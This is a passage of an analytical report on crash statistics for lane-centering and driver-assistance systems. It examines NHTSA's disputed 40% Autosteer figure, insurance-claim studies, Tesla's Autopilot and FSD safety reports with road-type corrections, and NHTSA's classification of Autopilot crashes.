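With f at 0.15, the BMW data are consistent with anything from no lane departure crashes while the system is on to about twice the normal number.

The formula also gives a reason to doubt that the system explains the Nissan Rogue's whole advantage. With an f of 0.15, a system that prevented every crash while it was on would give an equipped ratio of 0.85, but the Rogue's ratio was 0.75. A ratio that low would require an f of at least 0.25. If f was lower, some of the advantage must come from chance or from other differences between the cars and their owners, which agrees with the slow-road check.

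The PARTS studies have the same problem despite their size, because they include road departures on every type of road. If a fifth of these happen on roads where people use lane centering, and 15% of those would happen with the system on, then f is only 0.03. The interval of about 0.97 to 1.05 for all road departures would then be consistent with anything from no road departures while the system is on to nearly three times the normal number. PARTS can therefore show that fitting lane centering made little difference to total road departures, but not whether the system is safe while it is steering.

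Drivers may use lane centering more as carmakers extend it to more roads. In *Results from a Large-Scale Telematic Field Study of a Level 2 System*, LeBlanc, Leslie and colleagues (2024) studied 5,829 newer cars whose version of Super Cruise also works on divided roads with junctions. These roads have more crashes, so f could increase unless drivers use the system less there.

The formula assumes that lane centering affects crashes only while it is on. That may be wrong. Drivers might, for example, get used to handling a phone with the system on and then do it when steering by hand. Comparing cars by equipment would count the resulting crashes as an effect of lane centering, whereas comparing driving with the system on and off would wrongly add them to the manual baseline. Comparing by equipment would also count crashes that happen a few seconds after the system switches off, without needing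 a rule for assigning them to a mode.

These advantages are of little use without far more data. If Super Cruise prevented a fifth of the relevant crashes while it was on, and drivers had it on for a fifth of the time, equipped cars would have 4% fewer of those crashes. Leslie and colleagues calculated that, if a quarter of the cars had the system, they would need 14,542 crashes for an 80% chance of detecting that reduction. The largest group in their own tests of equipped cars contained 73 crashes.

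## Did Teslas crash less after Autosteer was installed?

The data that Tesla and NHTSA have released are not enough to tell whether Teslas crashed less after Autosteer was installed. NHTSA reported in 2017 that crashes in which airbags deployed had fallen by almost 40% per mile after Teslas received Autosteer, but its calculation left out many of the miles driven beforehand. Among the few cars with complete mileage records, the crash rate rose by 59%, though that figure is unreliable too.

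In October 2015, Tesla added Autosteer to cars already on the road through a software update. This made it possible to compare crash rates before and after the update for the same cars and owners, which avoids the differences between buyers that weaken the Nissan and BMW results.

### The 40% claim

NHTSA published the figure in January 2017, when it closed an investigation opened after a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida. The closing report, *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), found no defect. In a short passage, it compared airbag deployments per mile before and after Autosteer was installed in 43,781 Teslas with Autopilot (Model S cars from model years 2014 to 2016 and Model X cars from 2016). It gave the two rates in a chart, but not the crash counts or mileage used to calculate them.

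According to a footnote, the rates covered all miles, whether or not Autopilot was on. But on the day of publication, Korosec (2017) wrote in *Tesla's Autopilot Tech Has Made Its Cars 40% Safer* that the data supported Tesla chief executive Elon Musk's claims that Autopilot was preventing accidents. Tesla was still citing the 40% figure in March 2018, after another driver died in a crash with Autopilot on.

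In May 2018, NHTSA called the analysis behind the figure a "cursory comparison" that "did not assess the effectiveness of this technology" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The agency had wanted to know whether cars with Autosteer crashed more, because that might have justified further investigation. A rough check may be enough for that purpose, but failing to find an increase in crashes is a much weaker result than showing that Autosteer reduces them.

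Quality Control Systems, a data analysis company in Maryland, had requested the underlying data in February 2017 and sued the Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, that June. NHTSA argued that releasing the data would harm Tesla's competitive position. *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*, by Safety Research & Strategies, reports that a federal judge found this argument unconvincing in September 2018. The founder of Safety Research & Strategies often works with the president of Quality Control Systems. NHTSA released the spreadsheet in November 2018, 641 days after the request.

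### How missing mileage produced the fall

NHTSA asked Tesla for each car's mileage when it received Autosteer. Tesla instead supplied two odometer readings, the last one before installation and the next one after it. Matching readings give the exact mileage at installation, but when the readings differ, nobody outside Tesla can tell how many of the miles in between came before Autosteer.

Suppose a car's last mileage reading before Autosteer was installed was 1,000 miles, its next reading was 9,000 and its final reading was 16,000. NHTSA would have counted 1,000 miles before installation and 7,000 after it, and ignored the 8,000 in between. But if the airbag had gone off at 5,000 miles, before installation, NHTSA would still have counted the crash.

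Quality Control Systems' *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) groups the cars by which readings they had. The rates in brackets are airbag deployments per million miles.

| Mileage readings | Cars | Before Autosteer | After Autosteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mileage at installation | 5,714 | 32 in 42.0 million miles (0.76) | 64 in 52.8 million miles (1.21) |
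| Gap between the two readings | 8,881 | 36 in 22.7 million (1.59) | 45 in 63.2 million (0.71) |
| No reading before installation | 14,260 | 15 in 0 | 46 in 78.4 million (0.59) |
| Neither reading (NHTSA assumed factory installation) | 14,791 | 3 in 0 | 32 in 41.5 million (0.77) |
| All cars, including 135 with other missing readings | 43,781 | 86 in 64.8 million (1.33) | 192 in 235.9 million (0.81) |

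The bottom row reproduces NHTSA's result. Dividing 0.81 by 1.33 gives a rate ratio of 0.61, or 39% fewer airbag crashes per mile. The 95% interval, calculated from the crash counts, is about 0.48 to 0.79, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the interval doesn't account for errors in the mileage, which the rows above show is wrong.

The table includes 18 airbag deployments that happened before Autosteer was installed, in cars for which NHTSA counted no miles from that period. These deployments add crashes to the "before" rate without adding any miles. If NHTSA had left out just these 18, the "before" rate would have been 1.05 and the fall only 22%.

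The 8,881 cars with a gap between readings show how much the missing miles matter. Quality Control Systems reports that the gaps add up to 2.6 times the miles that NHTSA counted before Autosteer in these cars, and to about 8% less than the miles it counted afterwards. Both comparisons imply a total of roughly 58.5 million miles. The result depends almost entirely on where those miles go:

| Treatment of the 58.5 million missing miles | Rate before | Rate after | Change |
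|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them, as NHTSA did | 1.59 | 0.71 | 55% fall |
| Count them all as after Autosteer | 1.59 | 0.37 | 77% fall |
| Count half as before and half as after | 0.69 | 0.49 | 30% fall |
| Count them all as before Autosteer | 0.44 | 0.71 | 60% rise |

For the same cars and crashes, the crash rate could therefore have fallen by 77% or risen by 60% after Autosteer was installed, depending on when the missing miles were driven. The rates before and after would be equal if about 71% of those miles came before installation.

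The cars with exact mileage offer a rough guide to how the other cars' miles were split. They drove 44% of their miles before Autosteer, and they averaged about 16,600 miles in total, close to the 16,300 for the cars with gaps. If the cars with gaps also drove 44% of their miles before Autosteer, about 70% of the missing miles were driven before it was installed, and the rates before and after would both be 0.56. This is only a plausible guess, because the two groups may have received Autosteer at different points in their use, but it is better supported than counting the missing miles as zero.

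Quality Control Systems also found that most of the missing miles belonged to cars with very few recorded miles before Autosteer. We would expect this if Tesla had an early mileage reading from many cars and no other until after the update. Much of the driving between those readings would then have happened before Autosteer was installed.

The missing miles could reverse the result for the whole fleet too. Adding all 58.5 million to the miles driven before Autosteer lowers NHTSA's crash rate for that period from 1.33 to 0.70 per million miles, which turns the 39% fall into a 17% rise. Even then, the 14,260 cars with no earlier mileage reading are counted as having driven zero miles before Autosteer. Those cars had 15 deployments before installation. If they had averaged more than about 1,800 miles each by then, their crash rate before Autosteer would have been lower than the 0.59 NHTSA calculated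 for them afterwards. The cars with exact mileage had averaged about 7,400 miles by installation.

According to NHTSA's report, about a third of the cars had been driven before Autosteer was installed. In the spreadsheet, 28,904 of the 43,781 cars, or about two-thirds, had some mileage before installation. NHTSA had counted "before" miles for only about half of those 28,904.

### Why the 59% rise is unreliable too

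The 5,714 cars with exact mileage have no missing miles to distort the comparison. Their crash rate rose from 0.76 to 1.21 per million miles after Autosteer was installed, a ratio of 1.59. The 95% interval is about 1.04 to 2.43, so the rise is only just statistically significant, even before considering any bias.

These cars make up only 13% of the total, and they don't seem typical. After installation, the cars in the table's other three groups had 123 deployments in 183 million miles, or 0.67 per million. The cars with exact mileage had 1.21 per million, which is 80% more, even though all the cars in both sets had Autosteer by then. The true gap is probably wider, because NHTSA left out some of the other cars' miles after installation. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, so the drivers, the cars or the records probably differed in some way.

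The cars that NHTSA treated as factory-equipped crashed 0.77 times per million miles with Autosteer, almost exactly the rate of the exact-mileage cars without it, which is particularly hard to reconcile with a 59% increase. Hackaday's *Does Tesla's Autosteer Make Cars Less Safe* (2019) combines the two groups and gets a 37% rise, although the counts in the table give 33%. It suggests that early adopters may have driven less cautiously or tried out the new feature recklessly, or that the first versions of the software had faults. Some of the supposedly factory-equipped cars must have received Autosteer later, since three of them had a deployment before installation.

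#### Cars that never got the update

The data also left out cars destroyed before the update, because NHTSA had asked only about cars that received Autosteer. A crash that destroyed a Tesla in the summer of 2015 is therefore missing from the "before" count, while an equally bad crash in the summer of 2016, when the car already had Autosteer, could appear in the "after" count. This survivorship bias makes driving before Autosteer look safer than it was.

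A small number of missing cars could account for the whole rise. At the later rate of 1.21, the cars with exact mileage would have had 51 airbag deployments before Autosteer instead of 32. If crashes had destroyed another 19 similar cars before they got the update, the true rate would have been about the same in both periods. That would mean about 37% of airbag crashes before the update wrote off the car, which seems plausible.

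Some cars wrecked before Autosteer was installed may be missing from the data. Of the 86 cars whose airbags deployed before installation, 83 went back into service and were driven with Autosteer, which Quality Control Systems calls remarkable. Airbag crashes often wreck cars, so a complete record would probably include more that never returned to the road.

Correcting for survivorship would make Autosteer look better in NHTSA's comparison as well, because including the missing cars would add crashes to the "before" rate. The missing miles bias the result in Autosteer's favour instead, and nobody outside Tesla can measure either bias precisely.

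#### Other changes to the cars

Tesla also added other features by software update before Autosteer. According to IIHS's *Reality check* (2018), Tesla switched on adaptive cruise control, forward collision warning and automatic high beams starting in January 2015, and automatic emergency braking and blind spot warning in March. Autopilot followed in October. So some of the miles driven before Autosteer were in cars without automatic emergency braking, while nearly all the miles driven afterward were in cars that had it.

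Niedermeyer (2019), in *NHTSA's Flawed Autopilot Safety Study Unmasked*, had doubted the 40% figure from the start for this reason. IIHS had linked automatic braking and collision warning to 40% fewer frontal collisions, so these features would make the period after Autosteer look safer even if the steering did nothing. Among the cars with exact mileage, the crash rate rose despite this bias, so the other features cannot explain the rise.

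The update that installed Autosteer probably also added lane keeping assistance. IIHS lists Lane Assist among the features that came with Autopilot, so many of these cars may have had no lane keeping assistance before October 2015. If so, even with perfect mileage records, a before-and-after comparison would be between cars with both features and cars with neither.

NHTSA could have checked for such changes by using cars of the same models whose owners never bought Autopilot as a control group. Those cars received the braking update at the same time and drove through the same winters. If their crash rate had also risen after October 2015, something other than Autosteer would probably have been responsible. NHTSA couldn't make this comparison because it asked Tesla only about cars with Autopilot. The data end in early July 2016, so the miles driven after the October update include a full winter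 but very little summer, and that alone could have affected the crash rate.

#### Crashes without a location on the odometer

Tesla did not supply the mileage at which each airbag went off, so Quality Control Systems could not follow each car up to its crash. It instead used a logistic regression that treated each car's driving before and after Autosteer as two separate observations and adjusted for the miles in each. The estimated odds of an airbag deployment were 2.4 times as high after installation (interval 1.57 to 3.8).

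That estimate is harder to believe than the 59%. Deployments doubled from 32 to 64 in the same cars, so the odds doubled before any adjustment. The cars also drove further after installation, so adjusting for mileage should have brought the ratio below 2. The ratio rose instead because, in these data, periods with more miles were less likely to include a deployment. Quality Control Systems suggests that the mileage records may be inaccurate, or that crashed cars covered fewer miles because they were being repaired or had been scrapped. If crashes reduce mileage, adjusting for mileage in this way distorts the result.

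The crash counts may also be incomplete. Quality Control Systems doubts that Tesla learned of every deployment, especially after a severe crash on a remote road, where the car might be unable to send its data. If Tesla got better at detecting crashes over time, the recorded crash rate would have risen without any change in safety.

#### Miles with Autosteer off

Both NHTSA and Quality Control Systems counted all driving after installation, including trips through town with Autosteer off, so their results are hard to attribute to the steering. The previous section's formula for equipped cars depends on f, the share of crashes that would have happened with the system on if it had no effect. Even if Autosteer prevented every crash while it was steering, f would have to be at least 0.39 to produce NHTSA's ratio of 0.61. It was probably much lower, because Tesla's manual told drivers to use Autosteer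 only on highways and limited-access roads, where crashes are rarer.

For the ratio to be 1.59 with an f of 0.15, the crash rate with Autosteer on would have to be about five times the normal rate for the same driving. That is possible for a first version, but it is a very large effect to infer from 96 airbag deployments. Tesla has never released the number of miles these cars drove with Autosteer on, so nobody else can calculate f.

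Tesla responded to the reanalysis by saying that the data covered only about 0.5% of the miles its cars had driven by then, Claims Journal reports. The small share is a good reason not to apply either result to newer software, but it doesn't justify the original calculation. By that time, Tesla had begun publishing its own quarterly crash rates with Autopilot on. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Claims Journal that NHTSA had probably made a "back of the envelope calculation" that took on more significance than anyone intended.

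Researchers may struggle to repeat this comparison for later versions. In April 2026, in a lawsuit brought by The Washington Post, a federal judge ruled that Tesla's hardware and software versions and its crash narratives could stay confidential, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). Without the software version, outsiders cannot easily tell which cars had changed or when.

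### Insurance claims for the Model S

HLDI, the IIHS affiliate, studied the same update using insurance claims, which do not depend on Tesla's mileage or crash records. IIHS describes HLDI's two comparisons in *Reality check*. One compared Model S cars from 2014 to 2016 that had Tesla's first set of driver assistance sensors with cars from 2012 to 2014 that had none. The other compared cars with those sensors before and after Tesla enabled Autopilot.

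| Insurance coverage | What it pays for | With sensors, compared with cars without | After Autopilot, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Damage to the at-fault driver's own car | No significant change | 13% fewer claims |
| Property damage liability | Damage to another vehicle | 11% fewer | No significant change |
| Bodily injury liability | Injuries to people outside the car | 21% fewer | No significant change |
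| Medical payments | Injuries in the at-fault driver's car | 29% more | No significant change |
| Personal injury protection | Injuries in the insured car, whoever was at fault | 39% more | No significant change |

The comparison before and after Autopilot is the relevant one, and its pattern is roughly what a useful lane system might produce. When a car drifts into a barrier, its owner files a collision claim, but usually no other driver files a liability claim. Preventing these crashes would therefore reduce collision claims, with little effect on liability claims. The liability reductions in the other comparison fit automatic braking better, since it prevents drivers from hitting the vehicle ahead.

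But Tesla also enabled Autopark, its automatic parking feature, in the same update. Scraping a pillar in a car park leads to the same kind of claim as hitting a barrier on a motorway, and HLDI could not tell the two apart. The result could also be due to chance. If there were no real effect on any of the five types of claim, and the types were independent, at least one would still appear statistically significant about 23% of the time.

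The period before Autopilot was also short, because HLDI used only the nine months after Tesla switched on forward collision warning. This removed most of the difference in safety features between the two periods, but not all of it, because automatic braking arrived about two months into the nine. The nine months ended in October, so they also left out part of the winter.

HLDI did not know which owners had paid for Autopilot, or whether it was on in any crash. If Autopilot caused the 13% reduction, the reduction among cars that had it would need to be even larger, because the sample included cars without it. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier IIHS estimate that only 6% of police-reported crashes are of the kinds partial automation could prevent on interstates. Unless owners often used Autosteer on other roads, most of the 13% probably came from something else.

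A later IIHS comparison of vehicles with and without partial automation found no reduction in insurance claims from these systems, the institute's president, David Harkey, told Reuters in March 2024, according to The Jakarta Post's *Tesla, rivals get low marks for automated driving technology* (2024). Harkey was speaking about several carmakers' systems, not repeating the Model S study, so Tesla's first version may still have had a small benefit.

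## What do crash rates with the system switched on show?

Tesla's safety reports consistently show fewer airbag crashes per mile with driver assistance on than with it off. For Autopilot, the difference could come entirely from the roads where people use it. For Tesla's more capable system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a large difference remains on every type of road. But drivers choose when to turn FSD on, and it does much more than keep the car in its lane.

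These reports separate miles with the system on from miles with it off, so low use doesn't dilute the effect as it does in comparisons of equipped cars.

### How Tesla calculates miles per crash

According to Tesla, each car records its mileage in each mode and sends an alert after a crash. Tesla then divides the miles by the number of crashes. It counts a crash only if an airbag or another single-use restraint, such as a seat belt tensioner, goes off. It attributes the crash to Autopilot mode if Autopilot was on at any point in the five seconds before the impact.

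From 2018, Tesla published three crash rates each quarter: with Autopilot on, with only active safety features on, and with neither. The second category is the closest match to lane keeping assistance alone, though its features also include automatic emergency braking. InsideEVs reported that in the last quarter of 2020, Teslas travelled 3.45 million miles per crash with Autopilot on and 2.05 million with only active safety features on. Tesla merged the two non-Autopilot categories in 2021.

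In November 2025, Tesla dropped Autopilot from its reports and began reporting FSD alone. In the first such report, it counted 715 major collisions, or one per 5.1 million miles, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). The figures below come from Tesla's *The Bigger Picture on Autopilot Safety* (2024), InsideEVs, Collision Repair Mag, EVMagz and Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026).

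| Report | Miles per crash, system on | Miles per crash, system off | US average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot, fourth quarter of 2022 | 4.85 million | 1.40 million | 652,000 |
| Autopilot, third quarter of 2024 | 7.08 million | 1.29 million | 670,000 |
| Autopilot, third quarter of 2025 | 6.36 million | 993,000 | 702,000 |
| FSD, February 2026 | 5.3 million | 2.2 million (with active safety features) | 660,000 |

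*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a blog critical of Tesla, reports that by November 2026 the company was advertising nine times fewer major collisions with FSD than for human drivers.

### The average American driver

The most quoted claims rely on the last column of the table, which is the weakest comparison. Tesla estimates the US average by dividing the miles that all vehicles travel by the number of vehicles involved in crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed away. Many of those crashes are too mild to set off an airbag, so Tesla counts milder crashes for the average driver than for its own cars.

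At the request of Reuters (2026), Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation using airbag crashes for both Teslas and the national fleet. Tesla's advantage shrank from tenfold to about threefold. The comparison is still uneven because the Teslas average 4.1 years old and the national fleet averages 12.8 years, and many of the older cars lack automatic emergency braking.

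Tesla also publishes separate US averages for highways and other roads, but these depend partly on its own data. The federal data have no comparable split, so Tesla assumed that crashes nationwide divide between the two road types in the same proportions as crashes in manually driven Teslas.

Differing definitions of a crash can also make automation look worse. Companies that run driverless cars have to report many minor incidents, while the usual data on human drivers include only crashes that police recorded. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the written descriptions of the incidents for *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, and judged that only 22% were, or might be, serious enough to report to police. Counting only those incidents, Waymo's driverless taxis had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas. If the 22% also holds for Waymo alone, counting every incident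 would have made its crash rate look about 45% higher than that of human drivers.

Comparing Teslas with the system on and off avoids most of these problems, because Tesla uses the same crash definition for both.

### Road type

In 2021, interstates carried 26% of the miles driven in the United States but had 10% of the crashes. The crash rate on interstates was therefore 0.385 times the national average (10/26), and the rate on other roads was 1.216 times the average (90/74).

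Suppose a system has no effect on safety, and drivers do 90% of their miles with it on interstates. Their crash rate with the system on, relative to the national average, is:

0.9 × 0.385 + 0.1 × 1.216 = 0.47

If only 20% of their miles with the system off are on interstates, the rate with it off is:

0.2 × 0.385 + 0.8 × 1.216 = 1.05

The ratio is 0.45, so the system would appear to prevent 55% of crashes while doing nothing.

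### Goodall's correction

These invented shares are close to those measured for Autopilot. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) adjusted Tesla's figures from mid-2018 to early 2021 to account for road type. Tesla had not published mileage by road type, so Goodall took the shares from an MIT study of 323,384 miles driven by 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas with Autopilot. Roads with speed limits of 55 mph or more, which Goodall treated as freeways, accounted for 93% of the miles with Autopilot on but only 30% of the miles with active safety features alone.

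The correction also requires knowing how much more often people crash on other roads than on freeways. Goodall estimated this from SHRP 2, a naturalistic driving study that recorded about 3,500 American drivers between 2012 and 2014. Weighted to match the ages of licensed drivers, the data showed 386 severe or police-reportable crashes per 100 million miles on freeways and 776 on other roads, or 2.01 times as many.

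Let r be the published crash rate, p the share of miles on freeways, and k the crash rate on other roads divided by the rate on freeways. The freeway rate is then:

F = r / (p + k(1 − p))

Goodall recalculated each rate as if 28% of the miles had been on freeways, as in SHRP 2:

adjusted rate = F × (0.28 + 0.72k)

In the first quarter of 2021, Tesla reported 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles with Autopilot. The formula splits this into 22.3 on freeways and 44.9 on other roads. Adjusting to a mix of 28% freeway driving raises the overall Autopilot rate to 38.6. The rate with active safety features alone rises only from 48.8 to 49.5, because its freeway share was already close to 28%. After the adjustment, the Autopilot rate is 22% lower than the rate with active safety features alone, compared with 51% lower before.

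The average advantage over all 11 quarters fell from 43% to 10%. The quarterly results ranged from about 30% fewer crashes with Autopilot to 9% more.

Goodall then adjusted for age. In a survey of 424 Tesla owners, fewer than 1% were under 25, compared with 12% of licensed drivers. Applying SHRP 2's crash rates by age gives about 617 crashes per 100 million miles for the owners' mix of ages and 685 for the national mix. Tesla's crash rates would therefore be about 11% higher if its drivers had the national mix of ages. This adjustment affects comparisons with the US average but not the comparison between Autopilot on and off, because Goodall had to assume the same ages for both.

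### How firm is the 10%?

The remaining 10% depends heavily on k. Goodall chose the SHRP 2 crashes that seemed closest to Tesla's definition, but acknowledged that the match was probably imperfect. Tesla's *Article 39*, a set of studies supporting its application to sell FSD in Europe, now provides more relevant data on airbag crashes by road type for manually driven Teslas in North America. From January to October 2025, highways accounted for 46% of those cars' miles and 19% of their major collisions, which makes k about 3.5.

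Repeating the calculation with other values of k changes the direction of the result:

| Crashes used to estimate k | k | Crashes with Autopilot, compared with active safety features only |
|---|---|---|
| SHRP 2, airbag crashes only | 0.9 | 47% fewer |
| SHRP 2, severe and police-reportable (Goodall) | 2.0 | About 10% fewer |
| All US crashes, interstates against other roads, 2021 | 3.2 | 24% more |
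| Airbag crashes in manually driven Teslas, 2025 | 3.5 | 34% more |

The first row is based on only about ten crashes. The last row covers the right kind of crash and make of car, but it comes from later years and defines highways differently. If 46% of the manual miles in the earlier period were also on highways, instead of 30%, the excess would be about 15%, not 34%. Tesla's Autopilot figures therefore can't show whether the system raised or lowered the crash rate.

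Goodall also assumes that the MIT drivers, many of them around Boston, were typical of Tesla drivers elsewhere, and that all driving on a given type of road is equally risky.

### Tesla's revised figures

In January 2023, Tesla replaced its earlier crash rates, saying it had found double-counted crashes, crashes in which no restraint deployed, and faulty mileage records. Goodall (2024) compared the old and new rates in *A note on Tesla's revised safety report crash rates*. The Autopilot rates fell by only 3.6% on average, but the rates without Autopilot were much harder to explain.

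A merged crash rate should lie between the two rates that went into it. Goodall found that it was higher than both in eight of the 11 quarters. In the first quarter of 2021, it was between the two but close to the higher one. The original rates were 48.8 crashes per 100 million miles with active safety features and 102.2 without, and the merged rate was 101.6. If Tesla had simply combined the two, its drivers would have had active safety features on for only about 1% of their non-Autopilot miles. That is very unlikely, because automatic emergency braking turns back on at the start of every drive.

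The revision raised Autopilot's apparent advantage for that quarter from 2.0 times as many miles per crash to 4.7 times. Goodall suggests that Tesla may have left out some of the driving with active safety features on, but could not confirm it.

Tesla's European application and its safety report also give conflicting crash rates for manual driving in the third quarter of 2025. The application lists 3,799 major collisions in 7.85 billion miles of manual driving with active safety features, or one per 2.07 million miles. The safety report gives one crash per 993,000 miles without Autopilot. The crash definitions are nearly the same, and older Teslas without the features drove far too few miles to explain the gap. One of the two baselines is probably wrong or leaves out a large part of the driving, and the apparent benefit differs by a factor of about two depending on which is used.

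### Full Self-Driving on each type of road

FSD is a Level 2 system, but it also changes lanes, takes exits, stops at traffic lights and turns at junctions. Reuters reports that Tesla's earlier figures combined FSD with Autopilot, so even the 2025 Autopilot numbers did not cover lane centering and adaptive cruise control alone.

Tesla's best argument is that it can compare its own cars with one another, using the same sensors and the same definition of a collision. The manual baseline already includes lane keeping assistance and automatic emergency braking. Tesla also separates the results by road type, which addresses the main flaw in its Autopilot reports. These are its figures for North America from January to October 2025:

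| Road | Manual: major collisions (per million miles) | FSD: major collisions (per million miles) | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 2,430 (0.213) | 142 (0.118) | 0.55 (0.46 to 0.66) |
| Arterial roads | 1,153 (0.459) | 29 (0.144) | 0.31 (0.22 to 0.45) |
| Urban collector roads | 6,275 (0.760) | 162 (0.383) | 0.50 (0.43 to 0.59) |
| Local roads | 2,810 (0.999) | 49 (0.597) | 0.60 (0.45 to 0.79) |

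Across all roads, the crude figures imply 61% fewer major collisions with FSD. If manual drivers had used the same mix of roads as FSD drivers, the reduction would be about 49%, so road type explains only part of it. There were also 48% to 59% fewer minor collisions with FSD, depending on the type of road.

This is much stronger evidence than the Autopilot reports, and chance is an unlikely explanation. The 45% reduction on highways is the most relevant result, because FSD has no junctions or traffic lights to handle there. But that reduction can't be credited to continuous steering, because FSD also controls speed and changes lanes, and most of the manual drivers may not have been using adaptive cruise control.

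The cars and owners may also differ. The FSD figures include only cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's computer and cameras, while the manual group seems to include every Tesla with active safety features. Owners who pay for FSD may be safer drivers. Koopman suggests in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that they may be older or live in places with better roads.

The mix of road types also affects the trend. Motorhead reports that the share of FSD miles driven on non-highway roads rose from 36% in the November 2025 report to 42% in October 2026. If crash rates on each type of road had stayed at their 2025 levels, that shift alone would have raised FSD's overall crash rate by about 7%.

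### Choosing the easy miles

Drivers can turn the system on when the road is quiet and take over when conditions get worse. Goodall notes that drivers often turn Autopilot off to change lanes or leave a freeway, which are both riskier than staying in lane. Koopman adds that FSD reportedly turns itself off in sun glare, which also makes driving harder for people.

Suppose the crash rate on difficult highway miles is four times the rate on easy ones, and 95% of FSD miles but 60% of manual miles are easy. Even if FSD had no effect on crash risk, its crash rate would be 48% lower than the manual rate (1.15 versus 2.2 times the rate on easy miles). The mix of easy and difficult miles would have to differ fairly strongly to produce this gap, but heavy rain, darkness, roadworks and dense traffic could all contribute to that difference.

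Tesla's quarterly counts contain some evidence of selection. On highways in 2024 and 2025, manually driven Teslas had 0.27 major collisions per million miles from January to March and 0.19 from April to September. With FSD on, the rates were 0.09 and 0.12. Drivers may have steered for themselves in snow and ice, which would move winter crashes into the manual figures. Alternatively, FSD might perform unusually well on winter roads. Its winter rate is based on only 26 collisions, but chance alone is unlikely to explain such different patterns. From April to September 2025, FSD's advantage on highways was 38%, rather than 45%.

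Autosteer may also have raised the crash rate in the manual baseline. If owners without FSD used Autosteer for their easiest highway miles, and Tesla excluded those miles from manual driving, the remaining manual miles would be harder than average.

Tesla acknowledges that it has not controlled for traffic, weather, time of day or driving difficulty, and calls the results associations, not causal estimates. It is less careful when defending Autopilot in its marketing, where it argues that customers are safer because they can choose when to use the system. That may be true, since a sensible driver would use it where it works well, but testing the claim requires data on all of a car's crashes, including those just after the driver takes over, not only those that happen while the system is on.

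### Crashes just after the driver takes over

Tesla's five-second rule deals with some of these crashes by preventing the company from counting a crash as manual just because the driver grabbed the wheel at the last moment. But federal reporting rules use a 30-second window, and Koopman argues that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard.

NHTSA examined 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have cancelled Autosteer without realising it. In 43 of them, the crash happened less than five seconds later. Tesla's rule should catch those 43 but probably misses most of the other 12, and Tesla counts every crash the rule misses as a manual driving crash.

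A small number of such errors could matter, because manual collisions greatly outnumber FSD collisions. On highways in 2025, the two crash rates would be equal if 104 of the 2,430 manual collisions, or about 4%, should have been counted as FSD collisions. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many should have been. A longer window would create the opposite error by attributing to FSD some crashes that drivers caused after taking over to leave the highway. Tesla could show how much the length of the window affects the results by publishing the counts at five, ten and 30 seconds.

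### Crashes missing from the data

Tesla doesn't learn of every crash. A car can send an alert only if it has a mobile signal and its antenna still works after the impact, and NHTSA found crashes that happened with Autopilot on but were missing from Tesla's data. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it received no data because the damage was so severe.

Even with perfect reception, Tesla would largely miss crashes that don't set off airbags or other restraints. NHTSA estimates that airbags deploy in 18% of police-reported crashes. The airbag figures may therefore leave out a minor sideswipe that happens when a car drifts out of its lane. Tesla's counts of minor FSD collisions fill part of this gap, because they include impacts that change the car's speed by at least 8 km/h without setting off a restraint.

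Missing crashes bias the rate ratio only if Tesla misses a different share of them with the system on than with it off. High-speed crashes are probably more likely to destroy an antenna, and remote highways are more likely to lack a signal. Because people use the system more on highways, Tesla would miss a larger share of the crashes that happen with it on. Comparing highways only with highways removes much of this bias, though not all of it if drivers prefer FSD on the emptiest stretches.

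### What Tesla could release

Tesla could publish the same table for Autosteer that it has produced for FSD. If it also separately reported highway miles driven with adaptive cruise control alone, the difference in crash rates between those miles and Autosteer miles would be much closer to the effect of the steering.

Separate counts by type of crash would be just as useful, because opposite effects could offset each other in a single total. Fewer road departures but more collisions with stopped vehicles would suggest that lane centering prevents drifting but makes drivers less attentive.

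Tesla also records each car's mileage by mode, so it could compare the same owners' crash rates across modes instead of comparing FSD buyers with non-buyers. Selective use would still be a problem, because the company says it cannot yet divide its fleet's miles by weather, traffic or time of day. In a June 2026 letter, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to make companies disclose the mileage, road types and methods behind their public safety claims (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

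## What do investigations of Autopilot crashes establish?

Investigators have identified several ways cars crash with Autopilot on, including one that could hardly occur with lane keeping assistance alone. They have not established whether Autopilot raises or lowers the number of crashes, because they did not know how many would have happened without it.

### How NHTSA sorted 956 crashes

The largest investigation is NHTSA's EA22-002, which ran from June 2022 to April 2024 and grew out of an inquiry into Teslas that had hit emergency vehicles. NHTSA's closing document, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes with a suspected link to Autopilot. Investigators had sources such as video, crash recorders and data logs for 446 of these crashes, and relied mainly on Tesla's written accounts for the other 510. The counts below come from NHTSA's supplementary summary.

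| Group | January 2018 to August 2022 | August 2022 to August 2023 | Total | Fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front of the Tesla hit something in its path | 143 | 68 | 211 | 13 |
| Tesla lost grip on a slippery road | 53 | 92 | 145 | 0 |
| Driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer | 55 | 56 | 111 | 0 |
| Set aside: another vehicle at fault | 83 | 82 | 165 | 4 |
| Set aside: too little information | 66 | 65 | 131 | 4 |
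| Set aside: Autopilot not fully on, or crash unrelated | 31 | 50 | 81 | 7 |
| Set aside: test version of FSD | 15 | 60 | 75 | 1 |
| Set aside: other | 0 | 37 | 37 | 0 |

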